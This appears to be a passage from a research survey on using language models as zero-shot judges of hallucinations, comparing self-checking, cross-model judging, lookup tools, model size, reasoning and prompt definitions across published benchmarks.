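Most of the tests described so far use questions that researchers chose. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead uses conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes. Its test set, AuthenHallu, comes from a public collection of a million chats recorded between April and August 2023. Ren and colleagues kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, removed harmful or redacted ones, and grouped the rest by topic. They dropped stories and computer code, which are hard to label objectively, and sampled 400 conversations in proportion to the size of each topic.

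Of the 800 answers, 31.4% were hallucinated. The rate was 60% for both maths and number problems and questions about dates and calendars. In one maths problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat. The chatbot made an algebra mistake and concluded that the bat cost minus 50 cents.

Six models with downloadable weights judged each answer zero-shot. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.48. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

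| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.633 | 0.645 | 0.639 | 17% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.539 | 0.721 | 0.617 | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.498 | 0.518 | 19% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.544 | 0.490 | 0.516 | 19% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.569 | 0.458 | 0.508 | 16% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.620 | 0.279 | 0.385 | 8% | 60% |

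Mistral-7B flagged so few answers that its F1 was lower than flagging every answer would give, but its flags were right almost twice as often as random flags would be. Even the best judge missed more than a third of the hallucinated answers, and Ren and colleagues conclude that such models aren't ready for use in medicine or law.

The labels cover more than factual correctness. Of the 251 hallucinated answers, 157 conflict with facts, 9 contradict themselves or the conversation, and 85 conflict with the user's request. In one of those 85, the user asked how to make amphetamines and the chatbot described what amphetamine is. As in MedHallu, a true statement that doesn't answer the question counts as hallucinated. A judge that checked only facts would miss many of these, so recall on this set doesn't depend only on the judges' factual knowledge.

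The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Three people labelled the first 200 conversations, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.59), and one of them labelled the other 200 alone. The scores are probably a better guide to small and medium-sized models from 2024 and 2025 than to the strongest current ones. For comparison, gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy of about 82% when Liu and colleagues tested it on factual errors, although it did worse on the natural errors.

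### Models judging their own answers

The model that wrote the answer is often the judge that needs the fewest extra resources, since it is already running. In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and an answer and asked it for the probability that the answer was correct. Later researchers have often cited this study as evidence that such self-assessments carry some information about accuracy.

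Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that models could often recognize their own false claims when shown them separately. The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. Both nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then wrote an explanation to match.

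GPT-4, for instance, answered that 9677 is not prime, then explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims in a new session and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these errors "snowballed" because the model generates a false detail to match an answer it has already given.

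Every claim in the second session was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Checking the claims was also much easier than answering the questions. For example, deciding whether a number is prime takes many steps, but testing a proposed factor takes one division. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they got all the senator questions right and their error rate on primes fell to 10% or less. Much of the original problem therefore came from committing to an answer too early.

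Checking is harder when it requires the same knowledge as answering. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions. It answered 75.5% correctly. They then showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked whether that answer was correct. It accepted 98% of the correct answers, but also 68% of the wrong ones.

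Gemma caught 32% of its errors and wrongly flagged 2% of its correct answers. This is a balanced accuracy of 65% and an F1 of about 0.46, compared with an F1 of 0.39 for flagging every answer. More than four in five of its flags were right, so a flag from this kind of self-check is strong evidence of an error. A pass is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since it lowered the chance of error only from 24.5% to about 18%.

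A model can reject an answer it has just given, even though it chose the most probable wording at each step. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still see that a suggested name is wrong, and a model that reads a finished answer can assess how well it fits the question. When the researchers gave Gemma a second try at each question, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Rejecting an answer was easier than replacing it, and when Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was correct only about a third of the time.

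Self-checks are also less reliable on some tasks than others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that they helped some models considerably, but that in other cases the results varied by model and sometimes by prompt wording. It suggests that a model's self-checks may detect shaky reasoning but miss fluent false answers. This is consistent with the gap between the prime number and trivia results, but those studies used different models, so the comparison isn't controlled.

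### Judging another model's answers

If a model accepts its own errors too readily, using a different judge should help. Gemma rejected wrong answers more often when it hadn't written them. Figures from Kumaran and colleagues imply that it accepted 68% of its own wrong answers, compared with about 31% of the most plausible wrong answers from elsewhere and about 1% of unrelated ones. This doesn't show that Gemma favours its own answers, because its wrong answers all come from questions it couldn't answer, whereas those from elsewhere may belong to questions it can answer correctly.

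Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations more carefully in *Verification Mirage*. Six models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers from all six in a new session, without being told which model had written them. The judges saw the image, so they had evidence to check against, but no text stating the answer. A statistical model adjusted for differences in how readily judges accept answers in general and how hard each model's errors are to spot.

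After this adjustment, all six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable ones from other models, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. For example, a judge that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own if the odds were 2.3 times as high, and 93% if they were 8.5 times as high.

One reason may be that the model makes the same mistake twice. Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their first, wrong answer, and in 79% of cases the new answer was the same or compatible with it. Hiding the answer from the judge therefore does little to make the check independent. In another test, the models checked and revised their answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and fewer than 6% were corrected.

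These models are small and the task is difficult, so the overall rates probably don't carry over to the largest models or to everyday facts. In a separate comparison, Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones.

Stronger models don't all show the same pattern. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own and each other's solutions to difficult maths problems. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to see. All three models caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, which had trouble finding errors in the other two models' solutions.

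Gemini also accepted 93% of its own correct responses but only 85% of GPT-5's correct responses, so a judge from a different model family can raise more false alarms even if it catches more errors.

These results make using a different model as the judge a sensible default, especially with small models. The benefit depends mostly on whether the second model has information that the first one lacks. A weak judge from another company may do worse than a strong model checking its own claims.

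### When the judge doesn't know either

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compared how well models answer questions with how well they judge answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated, without a source, four models' answers to 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. A model tended to judge better on the datasets where it also answered more accurately. GPT-4o answered most accurately on all six datasets and was the best judge in 19 of the 24 combinations of dataset and answering model. GPT-3.5 was only slightly better than chance at judging answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, whichever model had written them.

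A judge is therefore least reliable on the kinds of claims that generators most often get wrong. If a fact is rare in commonly used training text, the generator is likely to get it wrong, and a judge trained on similar text is unlikely to notice. A judge will also confirm a popular falsehood if it has learned the same misconception as the generator. Kalai and colleagues note that training text contains many factual errors, which models sometimes repeat.

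Ren and colleagues combined their judges by majority vote, and none of the three groups they tried had a higher F1 than the best single judge. A vote of five models reached 0.589, compared with 0.639 for Qwen-3-32B alone. The researchers attribute this to the models making the same mistakes, although adding weaker judges to a vote can also lower its F1.

Any judge that redoes the calculation can easily reject slips such as the bat that cost minus 50 cents or the wrong product of 13 and 745. A judge without a source can be quite good at catching errors of arithmetic and logic and still be poor at catching a wrong birthday.

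A judge without a source also cannot verify claims about events after its knowledge cut-off, the date its training text ends. Suppose that date is in January, and in June a chatbot with web access reports that a minister resigned in May. The judge's training text contains no report of the resignation and may well describe the minister as in office, so the judge cannot tell the true report from an invented one. If its instructions count unverifiable claims as hallucinated, flagging the true report follows them correctly.

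The judge can also make the opposite error and accept a false claim. If, in June, another chatbot using outdated information generates the claim that the minister is still in office, the judge will probably classify it as true. Both errors become more common as time passes after the judge's training, even though the model hasn't changed.

Many test sets can't show how well a judge without a source handles events after its training cut-off. The conversations in AuthenHallu, for example, date from 2023, before the release of the models that judged them, so those models' training data may have covered nearly everything the users mentioned. Scores on such sets likely overstate how well a judge without a source would do on current news. The size of this effect is unclear, because measuring it requires claims about events after each judge's cut-off, with true and false claims scored separately.

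### What lookup changes

If the judge lacks the knowledge to check a claim, the obvious remedy is to let it search. Legal citations are a good test of this, because a cited case either exists or doesn't, and no model has memorized them all. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and had eight successive versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of citations that were invented, or that attached the wrong name to a real reference, fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, while later versions cited more obscure ones, which are harder to check from memory.

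Their benchmark, from June 2026, has 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in US appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have written them, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 are statements by language models of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand. There are five kinds of error: a case that doesn't exist, a name that doesn't match the reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a false account of what the court decided. Most of the errors are inserted, so the results call for the same caution as those from other tests with inserted errors.

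Five models searched for the errors, first from memory and then with tools. With tools, a model could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, for up to 30 steps per excerpt, while keeping a running record of what it had confirmed. The scores measure how well the models found the specific passages that contain errors. About a quarter of all citations in the benchmark are hallucinated, so flagging every citation would give an F1 of very roughly 0.39.

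| Judge | Recall, memory only | Recall, with lookup | Precision, memory only | Precision, with lookup | F1, memory only | F1, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% | 0.452 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% | 0.374 | 0.400 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% | 0.320 | 0.270 |
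| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 0.207 | 0.186 |

Lookup raised recall for every model but lowered precision for three of the five. F1 fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B, though both drops are within the margin of error. Even GPT-5 with lookup was wrong in about three of every five flags. A few of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, since the searches also found more than ten citation mistakes made by the lawyers.

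Many false alarms came from treating a failed search as proof that a citation was hallucinated. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test portion that CourtListener couldn't find, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and often searched elsewhere. Much as with recent events, the judge treats a true claim's absence from its evidence, whether its memory or a database, as a sign of invention. Lookup reduces these gaps, but the judge still has to account for how complete its evidence is.

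GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations, even though each differed from the original by only a synonym or two. A model could do that from memory only if it had memorized the opinion's exact wording. GPT-5 caught just 53% of the wrong page numbers. The official page numbers of many opinions are available only in commercial databases, and about a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

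Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reviewed GPT-5's misses on three of the error types and found that many were unrelated to access. The model ran out of steps in 37% of the misses, sometimes after repeating the same search. Another 31% came from lapses such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. GPT-5 took 15 steps per excerpt on average, so lookup also takes far more computation than a single verdict.

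Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the highest F1, 0.688, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with access to the same database and the web. Its precision was 76%, nearly twice GPT-5's, but it found only 63% of the errors. Because both the model and the software differed, and there was no run from memory for comparison, it's unclear how much lookup contributed to the score. It would probably be more useful than GPT-5 to a court clerk who has to follow up every flag, though someone who must not miss a fabricated case might still prefer GPT-5.

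## Comparisons across model families and sizes

Every detection test involves two models, a generator that writes the claims and a judge that checks them, and summaries of this research often confuse their sizes. Evidence that larger generators hallucinate less does little to show that larger judges are better at detecting hallucinations, or vice versa.

A judge's F1 depends on how often the generator hallucinates. On RAGTruth, a judge that caught 85% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 15% of supported ones would have an F1 of 0.88 on Mistral 7B's responses but only about 0.61 on GPT-4's, even though its error rates were the same for both.

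To compare judges fairly, researchers have to give them the same answers. With one of the prompts Valjakka and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the human labels on 43 of 300 answers from one generator and 46 of 300 from another. Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, disagreed on 66 and 93 of the same answers. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Changing the judge affected the number of disagreements more than changing the generator did, although the generator made a clear difference for Gemma.

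### One family at four sizes

The cleanest way to study size is to compare models from one family, because they share most of their design and training. Volodichev and colleagues compared four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, as judges of the same answers. The answers came from RAGTruth's question set, TRIVIA+ and HaluBench, which combines six sources, including HaluEval. They first removed most of the HaluEval answers from HaluBench, because answer length alone separated the hallucinated ones from the rest almost perfectly. Flagging every answer would give an AUROC of 0.5 and the F1 in the last row.

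| Judge | RAGTruth AUROC | HaluBench AUROC | TRIVIA+ AUROC | RAGTruth F1 | HaluBench F1 | TRIVIA+ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.752 | 0.521 | 0.742 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.769 | 0.799 | 0.753 | 0.439 | 0.724 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.510 | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.622 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.495 | 0.306 | 0.622 | 0.516 |
| Flag everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.31 | 0.62 | about 0.52 |

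The two smallest models did no better than chance. Nearly all the improvement came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Doubling the size to 8 billion helped somewhat on RAGTruth and HaluBench but made no real difference on TRIVIA+.

Each model was tested with the prompt template, out of four, that worked best for it on validation data. The two smaller models did best with a shorter template that has no examples, while the two larger ones did best with a template that has eight solved examples, so the larger models' scores aren't strictly zero-shot. This difference in prompts probably doesn't explain the gap between the larger and smaller models, since the same four templates were tried on all of them.

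The Qwen2.5 family showed a similar jump in performance between sizes on MedHallu, where the 3-billion-parameter model flagged nearly every answer even when given the source, and the 7-billion-parameter model did far better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also reports that a model needs a minimum capacity to judge reliably, though that study covers answer quality in general. The minimum seems to lie between 2 and 7 billion parameters for these families, and it could fall as training improves. Smaller models may still hold useful information, since a classifier trained on Qwen3-0.6B's internal signals reached an AUROC of 0.87 on RAGTruth.

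### Nine judges of similar size

Volodichev and colleagues also tested nine judges from nine families, all with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on the same three sets. The table lists the year each developer published its description of the model, and the third column gives the number of solved examples in the template that worked best.

| Judge | Year | Examples | RAGTruth AUROC | HaluBench AUROC | TRIVIA+ AUROC |
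|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 8 | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.786 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2026 | 0 | 0.878 | 0.855 | 0.774 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 2026 | 0 | 0.843 | 0.848 | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2026 | 0 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.735 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 2025 | 8 | 0.752 | 0.834 | 0.747 |
| GLM-4-9B | 2024 | 8 | 0.725 | 0.753 | 0.683 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 0 | 0.688 | 0.754 | 0.688 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.771 | 0.664 |
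| Command-R7B | 2024 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.604 | 0.624 |

Qwen3.5-9B scored highest on every set in both F1 (0.623, 0.755 and 0.655) and AUROC. Gemma-4-E4B, with no examples in its prompt, had an F1 0.006 lower on RAGTruth and 0.004 lower on HaluBench. The RAGTruth test has 160 hallucinated answers, so differences that small could easily reverse on another sample.

Model size explains very little of the spread in AUROC. GLM-4-9B and Qwen3.5-9B have about the same number of parameters and used the same template, yet their AUROCs on RAGTruth are 0.725 and 0.909. Hallucinated answers in RAGTruth tend to be longer, so ranking the answers by their number of characters gives an AUROC of 0.720. Three older judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Command-R7B, scored lower than that.

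Training date looks more important than size. Models from 2026 took the top three places on all three datasets. The best evidence is a comparison within one family. Qwen3.5-9B, run with the same template as Qwen3-8B and only slightly larger, had a higher AUROC by 0.095 on RAGTruth, 0.024 on HaluBench and 0.034 on TRIVIA+. The RAGTruth gain is about twice the gain from doubling Qwen3's size from 4 to 8 billion parameters.

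Training on leaked labels doesn't explain the pattern well, although these results can't rule it out. RAGTruth and its labels have been public since 2024 and may be in newer models' training data, which could give those models an unfair advantage. But HaluBench also dates from 2024, and it shows the smallest gain of the three.

### Larger models on LLM-AggreFact

In October 2025, Bergeron and colleagues published a broad comparison that includes larger judges. It uses LLM-AggreFact, which by then had 11 datasets, including RAGTruth, WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) and ExpertQA (answers to specialists' questions). The table gives balanced accuracy for the general-purpose models and leaves out the trained detectors.

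| Judge | Parameters | Average of 11 | RAGTruth | WiCE | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 77.6% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not given | 77.2% | 86.1% | 77.7% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123B | 76.5% | 85.9% | 80.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 75.9% | 84.3% | 78.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 75.6% | 81.9% | 80.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 75.1% | 83.0% | 73.9% | 58.5% |
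| Claude 3 Opus | Not given | 74.8% | 81.8% | 75.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 74.5% | 82.6% | 76.6% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405B | 74.4% | 82.9% | 71.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Not given | 74.0% | 81.6% | 76.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 73.8% | 83.7% | 68.9% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 70B | 73.7% | 80.6% | 74.4% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 70.3% | 73.6% | 72.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 50.3% | 50.9% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
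| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 35.0% | 14.9% | 26.5% | 38.5% |

Bergeron and colleagues ran the three Qwen3 models themselves, with their own prompt and with reasoning switched on, and took the other results from a public leaderboard. Comparisons within the Qwen3 rows or within the Llama rows are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

Llama 3.1's average rose by 4.8 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, then fell by 0.7 between 70 and 405 billion. Qwen3's rose by 3.8 points between 4 and 32 billion. The gains on individual datasets differed between the two families. The larger Qwen3 gained 11.7 points on WiCE and 2.2 on RAGTruth, while Llama 3.1 gained 1.9 points on WiCE and 9.4 on RAGTruth between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Newer releases of the same size were not always better. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 averaged 73.7%, 75.1% and 74.5%.

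The top 12 models score within four points of each other, even though their known sizes differ by a factor of 100. None of them scored above 61% on ExpertQA, possibly because of faulty labels. Disputable labels could also compress the other scores, so the narrow range is weak evidence that the models are equally good.

Qwen3-0.6B scored 14.9% on RAGTruth, far below chance. This is probably because the prompt required a strict output format and the model often failed to return a usable verdict, as Alpaca did on HaluEval. When Volodichev and colleagues restricted the same model to "True" or "False", it scored close to chance.

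Older rankings are now mostly out of date. In 2024, GPT-4 led on ten datasets with an average of 75.3%. On the same datasets, Qwen3-32B averages 76.7% and Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, averages 72.8%, though the prompts differed.

### Judges that accept too much

A weak judge often gives nearly every claim the same verdict. If that verdict is "supported", the judge has an acceptance bias, and most of its errors are hallucinated claims it fails to flag. This bias lowers F1 much more than a bias toward flagging claims does. On a set where half the claims are hallucinated, a judge that flagged a random 5% of claims would have an F1 of about 0.09, compared with 0.67 for one that flagged everything, although neither distinguishes hallucinated claims from supported ones.

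The 2023 experiment with swapped dates, names and pronouns already showed acceptance bias. On average, the 17 judges passed most of the correct sentences but missed about half of the errors. Very small models may be close to guessing. In *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-3B failed on 43% to 47% of the items in three tests drawn from LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits. It also seemed easy to talk out of a correct verdict, failing in 139 of 148 cases where the user argued against the right answer.

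Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, measured acceptance more directly. They gave seven models the same zero-shot prompt and 3,396 short claims, each with the full text of a decision by New York's highest court. The claims imitate the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to say what a case decided. A quarter are supported by the decision, half contradict it, for example by changing "affirmed" to "reversed", and a quarter add something it doesn't contain, such as a precedent it never cites.

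| Judge | Accuracy on three labels | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

All seven models accepted absent claims more often than contradicted ones. Llama-3.3-70B was good at spotting contradictions but accepted almost half of the absent claims. It correctly labeled only 24% of claims that mentioned a precedent the decision never cites, compared with 95% for Gemini 3 Flash. Since Llama-3.3-70B is not a small model, acceptance bias isn't limited to small judges. The choice of test errors also matters, because this model would score much higher on a test with only swapped dates and reversed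 outcomes.

Some of the apparent mistakes are arguable. One claim describes an appeal about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the number of the law that the defendant broke, but that law covers leaving the scene of such an accident. Demir and Canbaz label the claim absent, and most of the models accepted it. Ding and colleagues would call it out-dependent, since it follows from the decision together with outside knowledge. Models with more legal knowledge are more likely to make this kind of "error", which can lower their scores on a strict faithfulness test.

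Other judges have the opposite bias. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues found that gpt-6-luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model than gpt-6-sol, missed only 2% of the hallucinated answers but wrongly flagged 70% of the supported ones. On documents with inserted contradictions, it missed 56% and wrongly flagged 8%. A model can therefore accept too little on one task and too much on another. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed their sizes and gpt-6-luna ran through an interface that only chooses between labels.

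Two judges of the same size can also differ greatly. Cloudflare's clef and Perplexity's pplx both have 27 billion parameters and choose from a list of labels. On RAGTruth, both rarely flagged supported answers, but clef missed 60% of the hallucinated ones, about twice as many as pplx.

The prompt can also reverse the bias. When Valjakka and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on the same 300 answers with two prompts, it had 60 false alarms and 33 misses with one, and 15 false alarms and 61 misses with the other. Small models therefore seem unlikely to have a fixed tendency to accept claims. A weak judge can base little of its verdict on the text, so the wording of the prompt and the model's default answer probably have more influence.

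### Recent commercial models

*When Citations Mislead?* tests two generations of a commercial model line, Gemini Flash. Accuracy rose from 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97% with Gemini 3 Flash, and the share of hallucinated claims accepted fell from 10.0% to 3.5%. But Demir and Canbaz also used Gemini 3 Flash to collect the real lawyers' notes that served as patterns for the test claims, so it may have had some advantage on those claims.

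Current models have more trouble with a larger test. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu et al., 2026) compared 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and five Qwen3 models, in English and Chinese. Language models had inserted errors, ranging from obvious mismatches to subtle changes, into Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. The 14 models had to find these errors using their own knowledge. They could also answer "uncertain" for half a point, so always answering "uncertain" would score 50%, the same as guessing.

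Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at around 84%, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. This range is much wider than on LLM-AggreFact, where a 4-billion-parameter model scored close to models many times its size, probably because these judges had to rely on memory, which favors the largest and newest models more than reading a supplied page does. The two tests also differ in their languages and in how the errors arose, so this explanation is unproven.

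Stronger models didn't always have higher recall. In one part of the test, judges read encyclopedia-style descriptions of people and things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 often answered "uncertain" to the English descriptions, which lowered their recall. Some smaller models flagged more of them outright, though Qiu and colleagues suggest that those models may have been overconfident. Because all the subjects were invented, a judge that flagged anything unfamiliar would get perfect recall, and this part of the test doesn't measure how many real but obscure subjects it would also reject.

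The lowest scores came from agent records, which are logs of a model planning steps, calling software tools and reading the results. All the errors, including made-up tool settings and misread results, could be detected by comparing parts of the log, but the highest accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Strong results on short texts evidently don't carry over to long records where the evidence and the error may be many steps apart.

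### Reasoning before the verdict

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The best way to measure the effect of this reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model, because two different models also differ in other ways.

The largest effect measured this way comes from a trained detector, HalluGuard-4B, which Bergeron and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B. Its average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 75.7% with reasoning and 67.6% without. On RAGTruth, turning reasoning off lowered it from 84.0% to about 62%. However, they had trained the model on verdicts with written reasoning, so it had learned to rely on reasoning. The effect could be much smaller for a judge without this training.

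Qiu and colleagues found that reasoning helped general-purpose judges only partly and that the model's underlying ability still limited the result. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, models with reasoning averaged 84.5 on a multilingual test of answer quality, while those without it averaged 75.6. Better prompts for the models without reasoning didn't close the gap. The reasoning models were also less easily swayed by long-winded answers. In those tests, though, judges decided which answers were better overall, and a judge can choose the right answer without being able to find an unsupported detail.

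Across two separate studies, Qwen3-4B scored higher with reasoning than without it. Without reasoning, its AUROC on whole RAGTruth answers was 0.769. With reasoning, its balanced accuracy on single RAGTruth claims was 83.7%, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.837 for a judge that gives only labels. The difference could have causes other than reasoning, since single claims may be easier to judge than whole answers and the prompt for the first result included solved examples.

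Comparisons between different models are less consistent. The reasoning model o3-mini-high beat GPT-4o on only two of the four sets of summaries described earlier, while o4-mini, another reasoning model, was better than GPT-4.1 at judging altered steps in mathematical solutions. Reasoning may help more when the check takes several steps, as in mathematics, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

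Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning by turning it on and off in the same model, and they can isolate size fairly well by comparing models released together in one family. Training date is harder to isolate because a new release usually changes both the training data and methods, and often the size as well. The closest available comparison for this is between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Model family combines many factors, since two developers' models differ in nearly everything. For commercial models, even size is usually unknown, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead could come from its size, its training data, its reasoning or a combination.

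## Experiments that vary the prompt

A zero-shot score depends on both the judge model and its prompt. To measure the prompt's effect, researchers change only the prompt and keep the judge and the answers the same. Scores have changed most when the prompt redefined what counts as a hallucination, and a weak judge with a suitable definition can outscore a strong judge with an unsuitable one.

### Changing the definition

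Valjakka and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took about 100 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One person checked all the answers for factual correctness and marked 401 as hallucinated, looking facts up when the dataset's short reference answer wasn't enough to decide. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (kappa = 0.81).

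Seven judges then compared each answer with its reference. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and instructed the judge not to use outside knowledge. The factual prompt stated that a reference can omit a claim without contradicting it, and instructed the judge to flag an answer only if it contradicted the reference or itself, or got a specific detail wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels (kappa) under the two prompts.

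| Judge | Llama-3-8B answers: faithfulness | Llama-3-8B answers: factual | Gemma-2-9B answers: faithfulness | Gemma-2-9B answers: factual | Mistral-7B answers: faithfulness | Mistral-7B answers: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
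| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Agreement with people was higher with the factual prompt than with the faithfulness prompt in 19 of the 21 comparisons. GPT-5.4 changed the most. On Llama-3-8B's answers, its false alarms fell from 110 to 20, while its misses rose from 1 to 13. On Mistral-7B's answers, it flagged all 153 hallucinated answers and 144 of the 147 correct ones when given the faithfulness prompt. Its F1 was 0.68, the same as if it had flagged every answer. The factual prompt raised this to 0.83. On all three sets of answers, Gemma-2-9B with the factual prompt agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 did with the faithfulness prompt.

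These results don't show that GPT-5.4 followed the first prompt badly. Most answers add something to the short reference, so a judge that applied the faithfulness definition literally would flag most of them. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same definition more loosely and accepted many true additions. It scored well because the human labels also allowed such additions. If the labels had measured faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 might have outscored Claude Opus 4.7, but Valjakka and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

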